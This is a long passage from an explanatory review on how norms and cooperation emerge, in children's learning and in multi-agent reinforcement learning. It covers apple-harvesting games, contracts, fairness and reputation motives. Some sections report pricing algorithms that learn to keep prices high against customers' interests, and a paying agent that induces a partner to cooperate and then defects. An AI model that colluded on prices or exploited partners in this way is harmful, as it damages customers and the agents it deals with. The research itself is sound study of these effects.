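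Some findings count directly against a dedicated mechanism. People of all ages confuse what is common with what is right. When children between 4 and 13 heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". If people had a mechanism that dealt only with rules about what they ought to do, they should not make this mistake so often.

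Heyes proposes instead that young children rely on ordinary learning processes that they share with many other animals. A Victorian child might at first stand up when an adult enters the room because this earns smiles. After enough repetition, the feeling of standing up in that situation becomes rewarding even without the smiles. Enforcement can start because children find familiar behaviour pleasant and so are friendlier towards people who do what is usual. Explicit thinking about what is allowed or forbidden comes later, and children learn it from other people, just as they learn reading.

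If this is right, an extrinsic reward can create an intrinsic motive, which is the reverse of crowding out. Societies would also have to rebuild the motives behind their norms in every generation. Heyes offers the theory as a hypothesis, and objections to the inborn view don't prove the theory true. The most useful evidence would show whether people's ability to handle norms varies with their opportunities to learn from others. Gonzalez-Cabrera takes a position between the two views, proposing that the ability to reason about means and ends, inherited from ape ancestors, evolved together with a newer human ability to share goals and intentions.

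### How advice becomes a prohibition

The content of a norm may arise without a social dilemma or any conflict. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, suggest that prohibitions can begin as advice. A parent who knows that some berries are poisonous may just say "don't eat them", which is shorter than giving the reason. The child may take this as a rule and later repeat it to others without any reason.

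To test this, they told American adults about an imaginary island where purple berries were poisonous to creatures called Glerks, or where something else, such as swimming in purple rivers, was dangerous. Each participant wrote what they would tell a child if they were a Glerk parent. Participants in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, instead of the original story, and then wrote their own.

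Over four generations, more and more messages gave an instruction without a reason. People who read the original story without writing a message rated their agreement that the action was forbidden at an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. By the fourth generation, average agreement had risen to 4.3, and agreement that Glerks are punished for the action had risen from 3.2 to 3.8. These changes are modest, but the original story didn't mention rules or punishment.

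The effect appeared even when the berries weren't dangerous to Glerks. When the story said only that Glerks found the berries "icky", later generations came to see them as forbidden and even unsafe. A rule also emerged for Glerks when the berries were originally dangerous only to another group, the Hibbles. When the chain began with a prohibition, people mostly preserved it, although some invented a safety reason for it.

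The participants wrote about imaginary creatures and never had to punish anyone, so the study shows how people come to believe in a rule but doesn't show how they come to enforce it. The original advice also benefited the person who received it. Partington and colleagues suggest that cooperative norms could start in the same way, because cheating damages a person's reputation, which gives parents a selfish reason to warn their children against it. They did not test this, but it would explain how a selfish calculation could come to feel like a moral duty.

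### Evolving motives for learning agents

Programmers can also let motives evolve in artificial agents. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, tried this at DeepMind with two five-player video games. In both games, agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are nearby, and a patch stripped completely never recovers. Agents can also fine one another, which takes 50 points from the agent being fined and 1 point from the agent imposing the fine.

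Each agent had a *policy network* that chose its actions and learned quickly, within and across games, by reinforcement learning. It also had a small *reward network* that computed an intrinsic reward from how much each player had recently earned. The reward network changed slowly through evolution rather than learning during play. The program copied the more successful networks in a population of 50 and made small random changes to them.

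In the five-player game, whether a motive to help others survives depends on whether the program selects on individual or group earnings. Suppose an agent's intrinsic reward is a fraction *w* of what the other four earn. Contributing costs it 6 units and gives the others 16 between them, so it contributes if *w* is more than 6/16, or 0.375. An agent with *w* = 0.4 in a group with four selfish agents earns 4 units, while the selfish ones earn 14, so selection on individual earnings removes the motive. But if all five have *w* = 0.4, each earns 20, compared with 10 in a selfish group, so selection on group earnings would favour the motive.

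Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements.

| Who plays with whom | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total of about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent, selected by that agent's own points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperative agents with one another | None | No better than random matching without a network |
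| Cooperative agents with one another | One per agent, selected by that agent's own points | Very high in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players, selected by the group's total | Very high in both games |

Matching cooperative agents with one another plays the same role as visible motives in Güth and Yaari's approach. It depends on a program that accurately ranks the agents by their recent behaviour. With a shared reward network, the agents didn't need to recognise one another. Policy networks still competed on their own points, but reward networks competed on the points of all the agents that used them, rather like norms that spread because the groups that hold them do well.

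Agents with the shared networks scored as well as agents whose programmers had hand-designed a dislike of inequality. The networks worked best when they responded to points that players had already earned. Networks that responded to what players expected to earn were less stable, because agents first had to learn to make good predictions. Different motives also seem to have evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find it rewarding when other players earned points. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to keep one another from taking too many apples.

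Each agent knew exactly what the others earned, which real agents seldom do. More importantly, all five players in a group had the same reward network, so no player could have a weaker motive than the rest and profit from their restraint. This excluded the selfish mutants that undermine punishers in Axelrod's game. A company could give the same reward network to all the agents it trains, but not to the agents they meet from other companies.

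## What do learning agents build when they pursue only their own reward?

Wang and colleagues evolved motives for their agents because agents without them earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The five-player game shows how this can happen. Suppose five reinforcement learners start by contributing at random in half the rounds. On average, two of an agent's four partners contribute, so the agent earns 12 when it contributes and 18 when it keeps. All five learn to keep more often, and their average earnings fall from 15 to 10.

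Random exploration is unlikely to lead them to cooperate. If each agent still contributes in one round out of ten, all five contribute together only once in 100,000 rounds, and even then each earns 20 when it would have earned 26 by keeping. The repeated game has an equilibrium in which everyone contributes for as long as everyone else does, but no agent can reach it alone. An agent that tries this strategy among four that always keep loses 6 units in the first round and never recovers them, so it learns to drop the strategy.

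Delay makes the problem worse in a fishery or an orchard. An agent gets its harvest immediately, but the depletion comes later and affects everyone, so the agent has to connect a poor harvest with what it and the others did long before.

### Fencing off the commons

Researchers call agents like these *independent learners*, because each treats the others as part of its environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of them in a video game called Gathering. The agents collected apples, which were worth 1 point each and grew back after a delay. An agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, but it could leave more apples for the agent that fired.

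After 40 million steps of training, agents seldom fired at each other where apples were plentiful. They fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for longer. In another game, agents playing two wolves learned to hunt together more when joint captures brought a larger reward. Selfish agents can therefore learn to cooperate when cooperation directly rewards each of them.

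Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a larger orchard. As in Harvest, apples grew back more slowly where few were left. An apple's chance of returning was 10 per cent per step with more than four others nearby, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. Each game lasted 1,000 steps and started with all the apples restored. One hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps.

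For about the first 900 games, the agents were clumsy harvesters and apples stayed plentiful. As they got better at harvesting, they collected fewer apples. At the low point, around game 1,500, they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. After that they learned to fire at rivals, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more abundant. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

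The beam helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled it, the agents often depleted the orchard before the game ended. Agents fired the beam to stop others from taking apples the shooter could take, not to punish overuse.

When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, it drove the others out of one area and harvested there sustainably, since any apple it left would still be there later. It collected more than the other eleven, which generally stripped the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. If one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up. Inequality was lower on maps without walls, where agents could not easily keep one another out.

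Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also divided fisheries into territories. But the agents' territories are not property as Hindriks and Guala describe it, where a latecomer gives way because both neighbours follow the same signal. The agents kept their territories by force. Late in training, an agent did better by firing no matter what the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not fired. Like the race for speed among trading firms, this pattern is social scaffolding and not a norm, because the payoffs pushed every group towards it.

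Agents would waste less if some gave way without a fight. Biologists call a stable ranking of who gives way to whom a *dominance hierarchy*, and have studied it in animals from house sparrows to elephants. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum et al., 2024) describes such hierarchies among learning agents.

In Hindriks and Guala's land game, self-interest could sustain a ranking in which the same neighbour always gives way, because that neighbour would do worse by fighting. The reverse ranking would be just as stable, so history can determine which neighbour ranks higher, unless one is stronger. A hierarchy avoids fights, but the lower-ranked neighbour gets an average payoff of 1, compared with 1.5 if the land goes to whoever arrives first.

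### Pricing algorithms that respond to price cuts

The best-known case of sanctions without any social motive comes from simulated markets. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds. The equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The firms face a social dilemma because both earn more at high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Customers are better off if the firms don't cooperate, because they pay less.

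Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had each firm set its prices by *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each firm's program had a table with an entry, Q, for each of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, where a situation was the pair of prices from the round before. The entry estimated the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

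new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation).

Here δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in these experiments, and α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The program began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest entry. Each entry includes the value of the situation that follows, so if a program cuts its price and its rival then lowers its own, the program records a lower value for cutting.

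The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues ran the main experiment 1,000 times and measured profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit in the one-round equilibrium and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit.

| Simulation | Average profit on this scale |
|---|---|
| Two firms, discount factor 0.95 | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
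| Two firms, discount factor 0.35 | 16% |
| Trained programs just after a change of partner | about 20% |

To find out what kept prices high, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut first earned less profit than it would have without the cut, typically 3 to 4 per cent less.

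Programs that could not remember the last round's prices could not respond to a price cut, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. This fits the theory of repeated games.

These learners may have succeeded where those in the five-player game would fail partly because the first steps towards cooperation lose them so little. A firm that charges slightly more than its most profitable price gives up almost no profit, whereas contributing always leaves a player 6 units worse off. The programs also had a lot of time to explore. With typical settings they took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take years in a shop that changed its prices every few minutes.

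### Is it really punishment?

Many economists reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. High prices alone are not enough evidence of collusion, since *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can sustain them without punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched off their learning. They confirmed the original result, since a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival nearly always cut its own price in response, just as it did after a price cut. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same level, or the same repeating cycle, from every starting point. The recovery after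 a price cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs had learned to punish a rival for cutting its price.

The programs also did badly against an opponent that did punish undercutting. It charged a high price until a program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it, and they never got the high price back.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan for each program against its trained partner. This plan could exploit the partner's reactions over many rounds, which a single price cut followed by a return to normal could not. It raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. In five pairs that they trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain was still 10.4 per cent. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the deviations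 that would raise their profits.

This is strong evidence that the programs could not deter a clever rival, but their reactions may still have mattered, since Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively when they lacked memory or patience. Punishing a price rise also doesn't rule out a norm, because a norm can forbid departures in either direction. In some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, people punished those who contributed more than they did.

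The programs pass all three of Anagnou and Salge's tests. Their prices settle down, high prices largely disappear when the programs cannot react, and identical settings lead to different prices in different runs. Anagnou and Salge use these programs to illustrate how arbitrary a norm can be. But each norm holds only between the two programs that learned it together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs, without further learning, prices fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 per cent. When Calvano and colleagues let their programs go on learning with new partners, profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to their old level. The programs had to learn a new arrangement with their new partners, whereas a newcomer to a village can adopt the existing one.

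It is also not an institution in the equilibrium sense, because in nearly every pair at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy. Part of the problem may be that each program trained with only one partner and adapted to that partner's behavior. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which programs that were given only their own last price kept prices high with unfamiliar partners too. Training with many partners might also help, since programs could not then rely on any one partner's behavior.

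More advanced learners may be better at punishment. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes neural-network programs whose behaviour is consistent with reward and punishment. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer type of learner that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. These programs could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of simulations, their punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from cutting was typically only hundredths of a per cent. These figures don't show whether a longer plan could exploit the programs, as it could in the simpler case.

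### Petrol stations in Germany

Firms seldom reveal how their pricing software works, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real markets. But Germany requires petrol stations to report their prices, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could look for the effects of pricing software after it became widely available there in 2017.

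The researchers could not see which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden increases in the number of price changes per day and in the speed of responses to rivals, to the price of crude oil and to the weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, which was true of about a fifth of stations. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

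Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in an article with the same title that adopting the software raised stations' profit margins by about 15 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the increase did not come only from better predictions of demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did.

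After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. This resembles punishment for undercutting more than the simulated programs' behavior did, since those programs responded to cuts and rises alike. An ordinary competitor would also match a cut, but if competition had become fiercer, margins should have fallen, and they did not.

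The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that programs pursuing only their own reward developed a norm themselves. Clark and Ershov point out that stations in the same market may have bought the same software. A supplier that collects data from all of them could coordinate their prices, and would then be partly responsible for the arrangement.

### Paying others to cooperate

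Agents can also change one another's incentives by offering rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while the other agent holds a lever. An agent loses 1 point for every move, so neither has a reason to pull the lever. Independent learners either stayed where they were or both headed for the door.

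One agent could solve the problem by paying the other slightly more than 1 point to pull the lever. But giving agents a "pay" button did not work reliably. A payment changes the other agent's behaviour only after that agent has learned from it, which may take many games, but ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what happens in the same game.

Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate network that decides what to pay for each action by the others. It learns in four steps:

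1. The agents play a game, and the network hands out payments.
2. Each agent learns from its own points plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with their new behaviour.
4. The network adjusts its payments in whatever direction would have earned its owner more points in the second game, after subtracting what it paid in the first.

Pairs of these agents came close to the best possible total reward of 9 in Escape Room, and groups of three came close to 8. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. This looks like a simple form of employment, since the cleaner had no reason to work except those rewards. Both agents started out the same, so either could have become the cleaner.

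The method assumes that agents cannot refuse payments, and that the payer knows the others learn by reinforcement and can observe or estimate what they see, do and earn. It also gives agents that use it an advantage over those that don't. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a payment network paid an ordinary learner to cooperate and then defected itself, so the two earned less in total than if both had cooperated.

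Payments work well in Escape Room because one agent gains enough from the other's help to pay for it. In the five-player game, contributing leaves a player 6 units worse off and gives each of the others 4. A contributor would therefore need a payment of more than 6, which no single player would make for a gain of 4. Two players could each pay 3.5 and come out ahead, but each would rather someone else paid, so the free-rider problem returns.

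### Contracts

A contract can solve this problem by binding everyone or no one. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) have one agent propose a contract before the game starts, with a rule for transferring reward between agents. The rule applies automatically if all the other agents accept it; otherwise, everyone plays the original game.

In the five-player game, one agent might propose that anyone who keeps their units must pay 7, shared equally among the other four. Keeping normally earns a player 6 more than contributing, so under the contract contributing is better by 1, whatever the others do. Everyone then contributes and earns 20. An agent cannot free-ride by refusing to sign, because its refusal cancels the contract and leaves everyone with 10, so it does better by signing.

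Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents will always agree on a contract that produces the highest possible total reward if they can observe the whole state of the game, the range of possible contracts is wide enough, and only one agent may make proposals. That agent can keep the entire gain. In the example, it could charge each of the others a signing fee of just under 10 units. It would end up with almost 60 units and the others with slightly more than 10 each, barely better off than without a contract. If several agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

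The researchers tested contracts in five games with groups of two, four and eight agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, groups of every size reached the highest possible total reward. More complex games required training in two stages. The agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. Trained this way, they nearly always did at least as well as a single program that controlled all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma.

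For each game, the researchers designed a type of contract, such as a payment for each piece of pollution removed, and the agents chose only the amount. The program that ran the game enforced the contract by changing the agents' rewards, so they could not break it. The signed contract works like an institution, but it depends on an enforcer that the agents did not create and do not have to maintain. If the agents had to enforce their own contracts, they would face the second-order free-rider problem.

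## Do fairness and reputation motives help learning agents cooperate?

Intrinsic rewards can lead agents to cooperate without an outside enforcer like the one that upholds the contracts. Most of the motives programmers have tried come from studies of people, starting with a dislike of unequal outcomes.

### Fairness as a formula

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people lose something when they earn less than others, and also when they earn more. Economists call this *inequity aversion*. In a group of N players, player i has the utility

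Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ is the player's own payoff, and each sum runs over the other players. The α term represents envy and adds up how far the player is behind everyone who earned more. The β term represents guilt and adds up how far the player is ahead of everyone who earned less. Dividing by N − 1 averages both totals, so α and β mean the same thing in groups of different sizes.

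In the five-player game, a lone free-rider ends with 26 units and the other four with 16. The free-rider is 10 units ahead of each of them, so its utility is 26 − 10β. If it contributes instead, everyone ends with 20, so its utility is 20. Contributing is therefore better if β is above 0.6.

This guilt depends on what the others do. Suppose one of the other four players keeps and three contribute. A player who contributes then gets 16, which is 10 less than the free-rider, while a player who keeps gets 22, which is 10 more than each of the three contributors. Contributing is now better only if β is above 0.8 + α/3. If nobody else contributes, keeping causes no guilt, so everyone keeping is still an equilibrium.

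Envy makes contributing less attractive, but it can also motivate fines. Suppose a contributor can pay 1 unit to take 7 from the only free-rider, and nobody else fines them. The gap between the two shrinks from 10 to 4, which reduces the punisher's envy by 1.5α. But the punisher also falls 1 unit behind each of the other three contributors, which adds 0.75α. Fining is therefore worth the 1 unit if α is above about 1.33. If the fine took only 3 units, it would not be worthwhile at any α.

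### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind gave these motives to groups of five reinforcement learners. The agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple-collecting games in which Wang and colleagues later evolved motives.

In Cleanup, new waste appears in the river in about half the steps, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Each game of Cleanup starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back each step is 5 per cent if at least three other apples remain nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. Agents in both games see only the 15-by-15 area around them and can fine one another.

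Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but these agents earn points at different moments. An agent that has just eaten an apple would look rich next to one that ate a step earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare running totals that fade over time:

eₜ = γλ × eₜ₋₁ + rₜ.

The new total e is the old one multiplied by a fading factor, γλ, plus the latest reward, r. If the factor is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it and as about 0.35 ten steps later. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 or a guilt weight of 0.05. The guilt weight is much smaller than the 0.6 in the five-player game, but the penalty lowers the agent's reward at every step until its lead fades. With a factor of 0.9, a lead of one apple over everyone else would lower the agent's reward by 0.5 in total.

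Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river, and the group collected far more than ordinary learners did. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it gives the others more apples to eat. But the method needed many guilty agents. Envy did not help in this game. An envious agent can fine one that never cleans, but the fine doesn't make cleaning itself more rewarding.

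In Harvest, guilt helped agents cooperate only a little, but envy helped a lot, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined the others when they took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. Fining a richer agent reduced the envious agent's own penalty from envy, so enforcement did not create a second-order free-rider problem for it. But the fines destroyed a great deal of reward, much as they did in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's groups that could fine one another but not talk.

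Hughes and colleagues think these motives help because guilt or a fine follows selfish behaviour almost immediately, long before the damage does. To test this, they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, and the benefits disappeared. This fits their explanation, although any reward is harder for agents to learn from when it arrives late.

### How much should an agent care about the others?

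A simpler idea is to give every agent the group's total reward. In the five-player game, each contribution raises the total by 10, so all five would contribute. In longer games this often fails because an agent also gets credit for what the others do, and may learn to do little itself. The problem grows with group size. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games for testing learning agents, includes both individual and common rewards so that researchers can compare them.

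McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tried something in between. They borrowed a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which describes how someone would like to divide rewards between themselves and others. It is an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward).

An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° that the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far its actual angle is from the target. A lone free-rider in the five-player game has an angle of about 32°. If the other four players contribute, an agent with a target of 45° would therefore contribute too if each degree away from the target lowered its reward by more than about 0.45 units. It would also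 avoid the penalty if nobody contributed, since that gives 45° as well.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score in the table runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

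| Target angles | Total reward, Harvest | Equality, Harvest | Total reward, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent had a target of 90°, most worked for the others and a few collected the apples. A group's total can therefore be high even when most of its members get almost nothing. The mixed populations with an average target of 75° did much better in Cleanup and divided the apples far more equally. Within such a population, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while there were still apples to eat.

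McKee and colleagues credit the variety of motives, but they didn't train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the level of concern for others may have mattered more than the variety. In Cleanup, they also found no clear sign that more varied targets improved results in populations with a high average target.

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, provide some support for mixtures. After they searched for the best settings for each kind of population, mixed groups beat uniform ones by a wide margin in Cleanup. They also tested curiosity, a bonus for observations that the agent failed to predict, and social influence, a bonus for changing what other agents do. An agent can generate either motive without knowing anyone else's reward. Both improved only slightly on ordinary learning in Cleanup, whereas the best groups with social value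 orientation split into skilled cleaners and skilled eaters.

In Harvest, the methods that trained agents individually all did about equally well. The best average target for a mixed group was 15° in Harvest and 75° in Cleanup, so a target tuned for one game would have been a bad choice for the other. Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most a million steps, which is very short for these games, and the self-generated motives might have done better with more training.

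### Must agents see one another's rewards?

Fairness motives require an agent to know other agents' rewards, which it seldom does outside a simulation. A company's trading program, for example, has access to a rival's prices but not its profits. Past rewards can also be a misleading measure of how well off an agent is. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though it will soon have apples to eat.

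Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, dealt with the second problem by having agents compare future rewards. Their formula also combines concern for others with a preference for equality. With equal weight on an agent's own reward and the others' average, it is

u = (½ × own^ρ + ½ × others^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ is 1, this is the ordinary average. A lone free-rider in the five-player game then gets a utility of 21, compared with 20 for contributing. If ρ is −1, unequal outcomes count for less, and the free-rider's utility falls to about 19.8, so contributing is better. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents with the combined motive collected more and shared it more equally than agents with inequity aversion alone, though they still had to know one another's rewards.

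*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it learned to estimate the other agents' rewards from what happens to them. For example, an agent that has learned how much reward it gets from eating an apple can estimate how much another agent gets from eating one. Some agents also used a *look-ahead*, which adds an estimate of the reward another agent is about to receive.

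They compared inequity aversion with benevolence, a motive that simply rewards an agent when the others do well. These are the results for groups of five in Cleanup:

| Motive | How the agent uses others' rewards | Apples for the group | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not at all | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
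| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates added to its own reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates that change how strongly it learns from each action | 1,286 | 83 |

The benevolent agents that knew the true rewards split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They did better than agents that knew the true rewards, probably because they used look-ahead and those agents did not. Without look-ahead, a strong dislike of being ahead of others made agents stop eating.

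Results in Harvest were less encouraging. Ordinary learners in groups of seven collected 211 points. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards averaged −1,935, because in some runs they kept firing at one another. With estimates of those rewards and the look-ahead, inequity-averse agents collected 271. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy made Harvest groups wasteful but sustainable, so envy's success in Harvest seems to depend on the exact game and training method.

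Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents a view of the whole map in these experiments. When each agent could see only the area around it, as in the original games, the look-ahead produced false gaps between agents, and inequity aversion no longer led to cooperation. Benevolent agents that used the estimates to adjust their learning still cooperated. During training, though, every agent received all the others' observations and actions. Competing companies might be no more willing to share this information than their rewards.

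### Unequal and selfish partners

In the five-player game, everyone starts with the same amount, so a difference in earnings is a sign that somebody isn't cooperating. This is no longer true if one player has a private income of 10 units. If everyone contributes, that player ends with 30 and the others with 20, so the others feel envy despite full cooperation. If one of them keeps their contribution instead, they draw level with the rich player at 26 and are ahead of only three people. The guilt needed to make them contribute therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.8 + α/3.

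Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found similar problems among learning agents in *Fairness over Equality*. Ten agents played Harvest, where apples were worth 0.5 points to half of them and 1.5 to the rest. With inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, the low earners fired at the high earners, which temporarily removed them from the game and narrowed the gap. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity aversion also did poorly in Cleanup and Harvest when some agents started closer to the apples.

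Demir and colleagues' solution was to rescale each agent's recent earnings so that 0 is the lowest level that agent has reached in the game and 1 is the highest, and to compare these scores instead of points. They also gave more influential agents stronger social motives, and had agents pass on estimates of how others were doing so that no agent needed to see all the others at once. In Harvest, low earners stopped singling out high earners, and both groups cooperated more.

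This avoids punishing an agent for being productive, but it also builds in the designer's view of what is fair. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples could get a high score on a day when it collects only a few, because that is more than usual for it. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares or shares that reflect what each person can produce.

Selfish partners are a problem even when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose four of the five players have a guilt weight of 0.7 and no envy, and the fifth is selfish. Each guilty player then has at most three other contributors, and will contribute only if their guilt weight is above 0.8, so all four stop. With a weight of 0.9 they would continue, but the selfish player would get 26 units and each of them would get 16. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, and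 that the designer must choose the right mixture of motives for each game. Evolving the motives, as Wang and colleagues did, would leave less for the designer to choose.

### A motive for reputation

An agent can also compare how much it contributes with how much others contribute, and ignore what anyone earns. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave agents in Cleanup the intrinsic reward

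−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is how much waste the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. They set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. Agents therefore lost a lot of reward for cleaning less than average and a little for cleaning more. The researchers interpret this as a concern for reputation, since people who contribute less than their peers make less attractive partners.

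In the five-player game, a penalty of 0.8 for each unit below the average contribution would sustain cooperation. A lone free-rider would be 8 units below the average and lose 6.4, which is more than the 6 it gains by not contributing. But if nobody contributed, nobody would be below average, so this motive also supports more than one equilibrium.

The researchers compared the agents with 120 people, who played in groups of five. In seven rounds, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In another seven, the other players looked the same and their contributions were hidden. The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they could identify one another.

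For the agents, this result was almost built in, because anonymity scrambled the information that their motive depended on. It is more informative that the agents, like people, took turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories. Groups that took turns more also earned more. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, suggests that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer, so others can learn to take over. But five agents exploring at random are very unlikely to each stay in their own part of the river long enough to learn that territories work.

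They also argue that fairness motives would not explain why anonymity hurts cooperation, since these depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. But people could also fine one another, and free-riders are easier to fine when everyone can identify them. Fear of fines may therefore partly explain why people cooperated less when they were anonymous.

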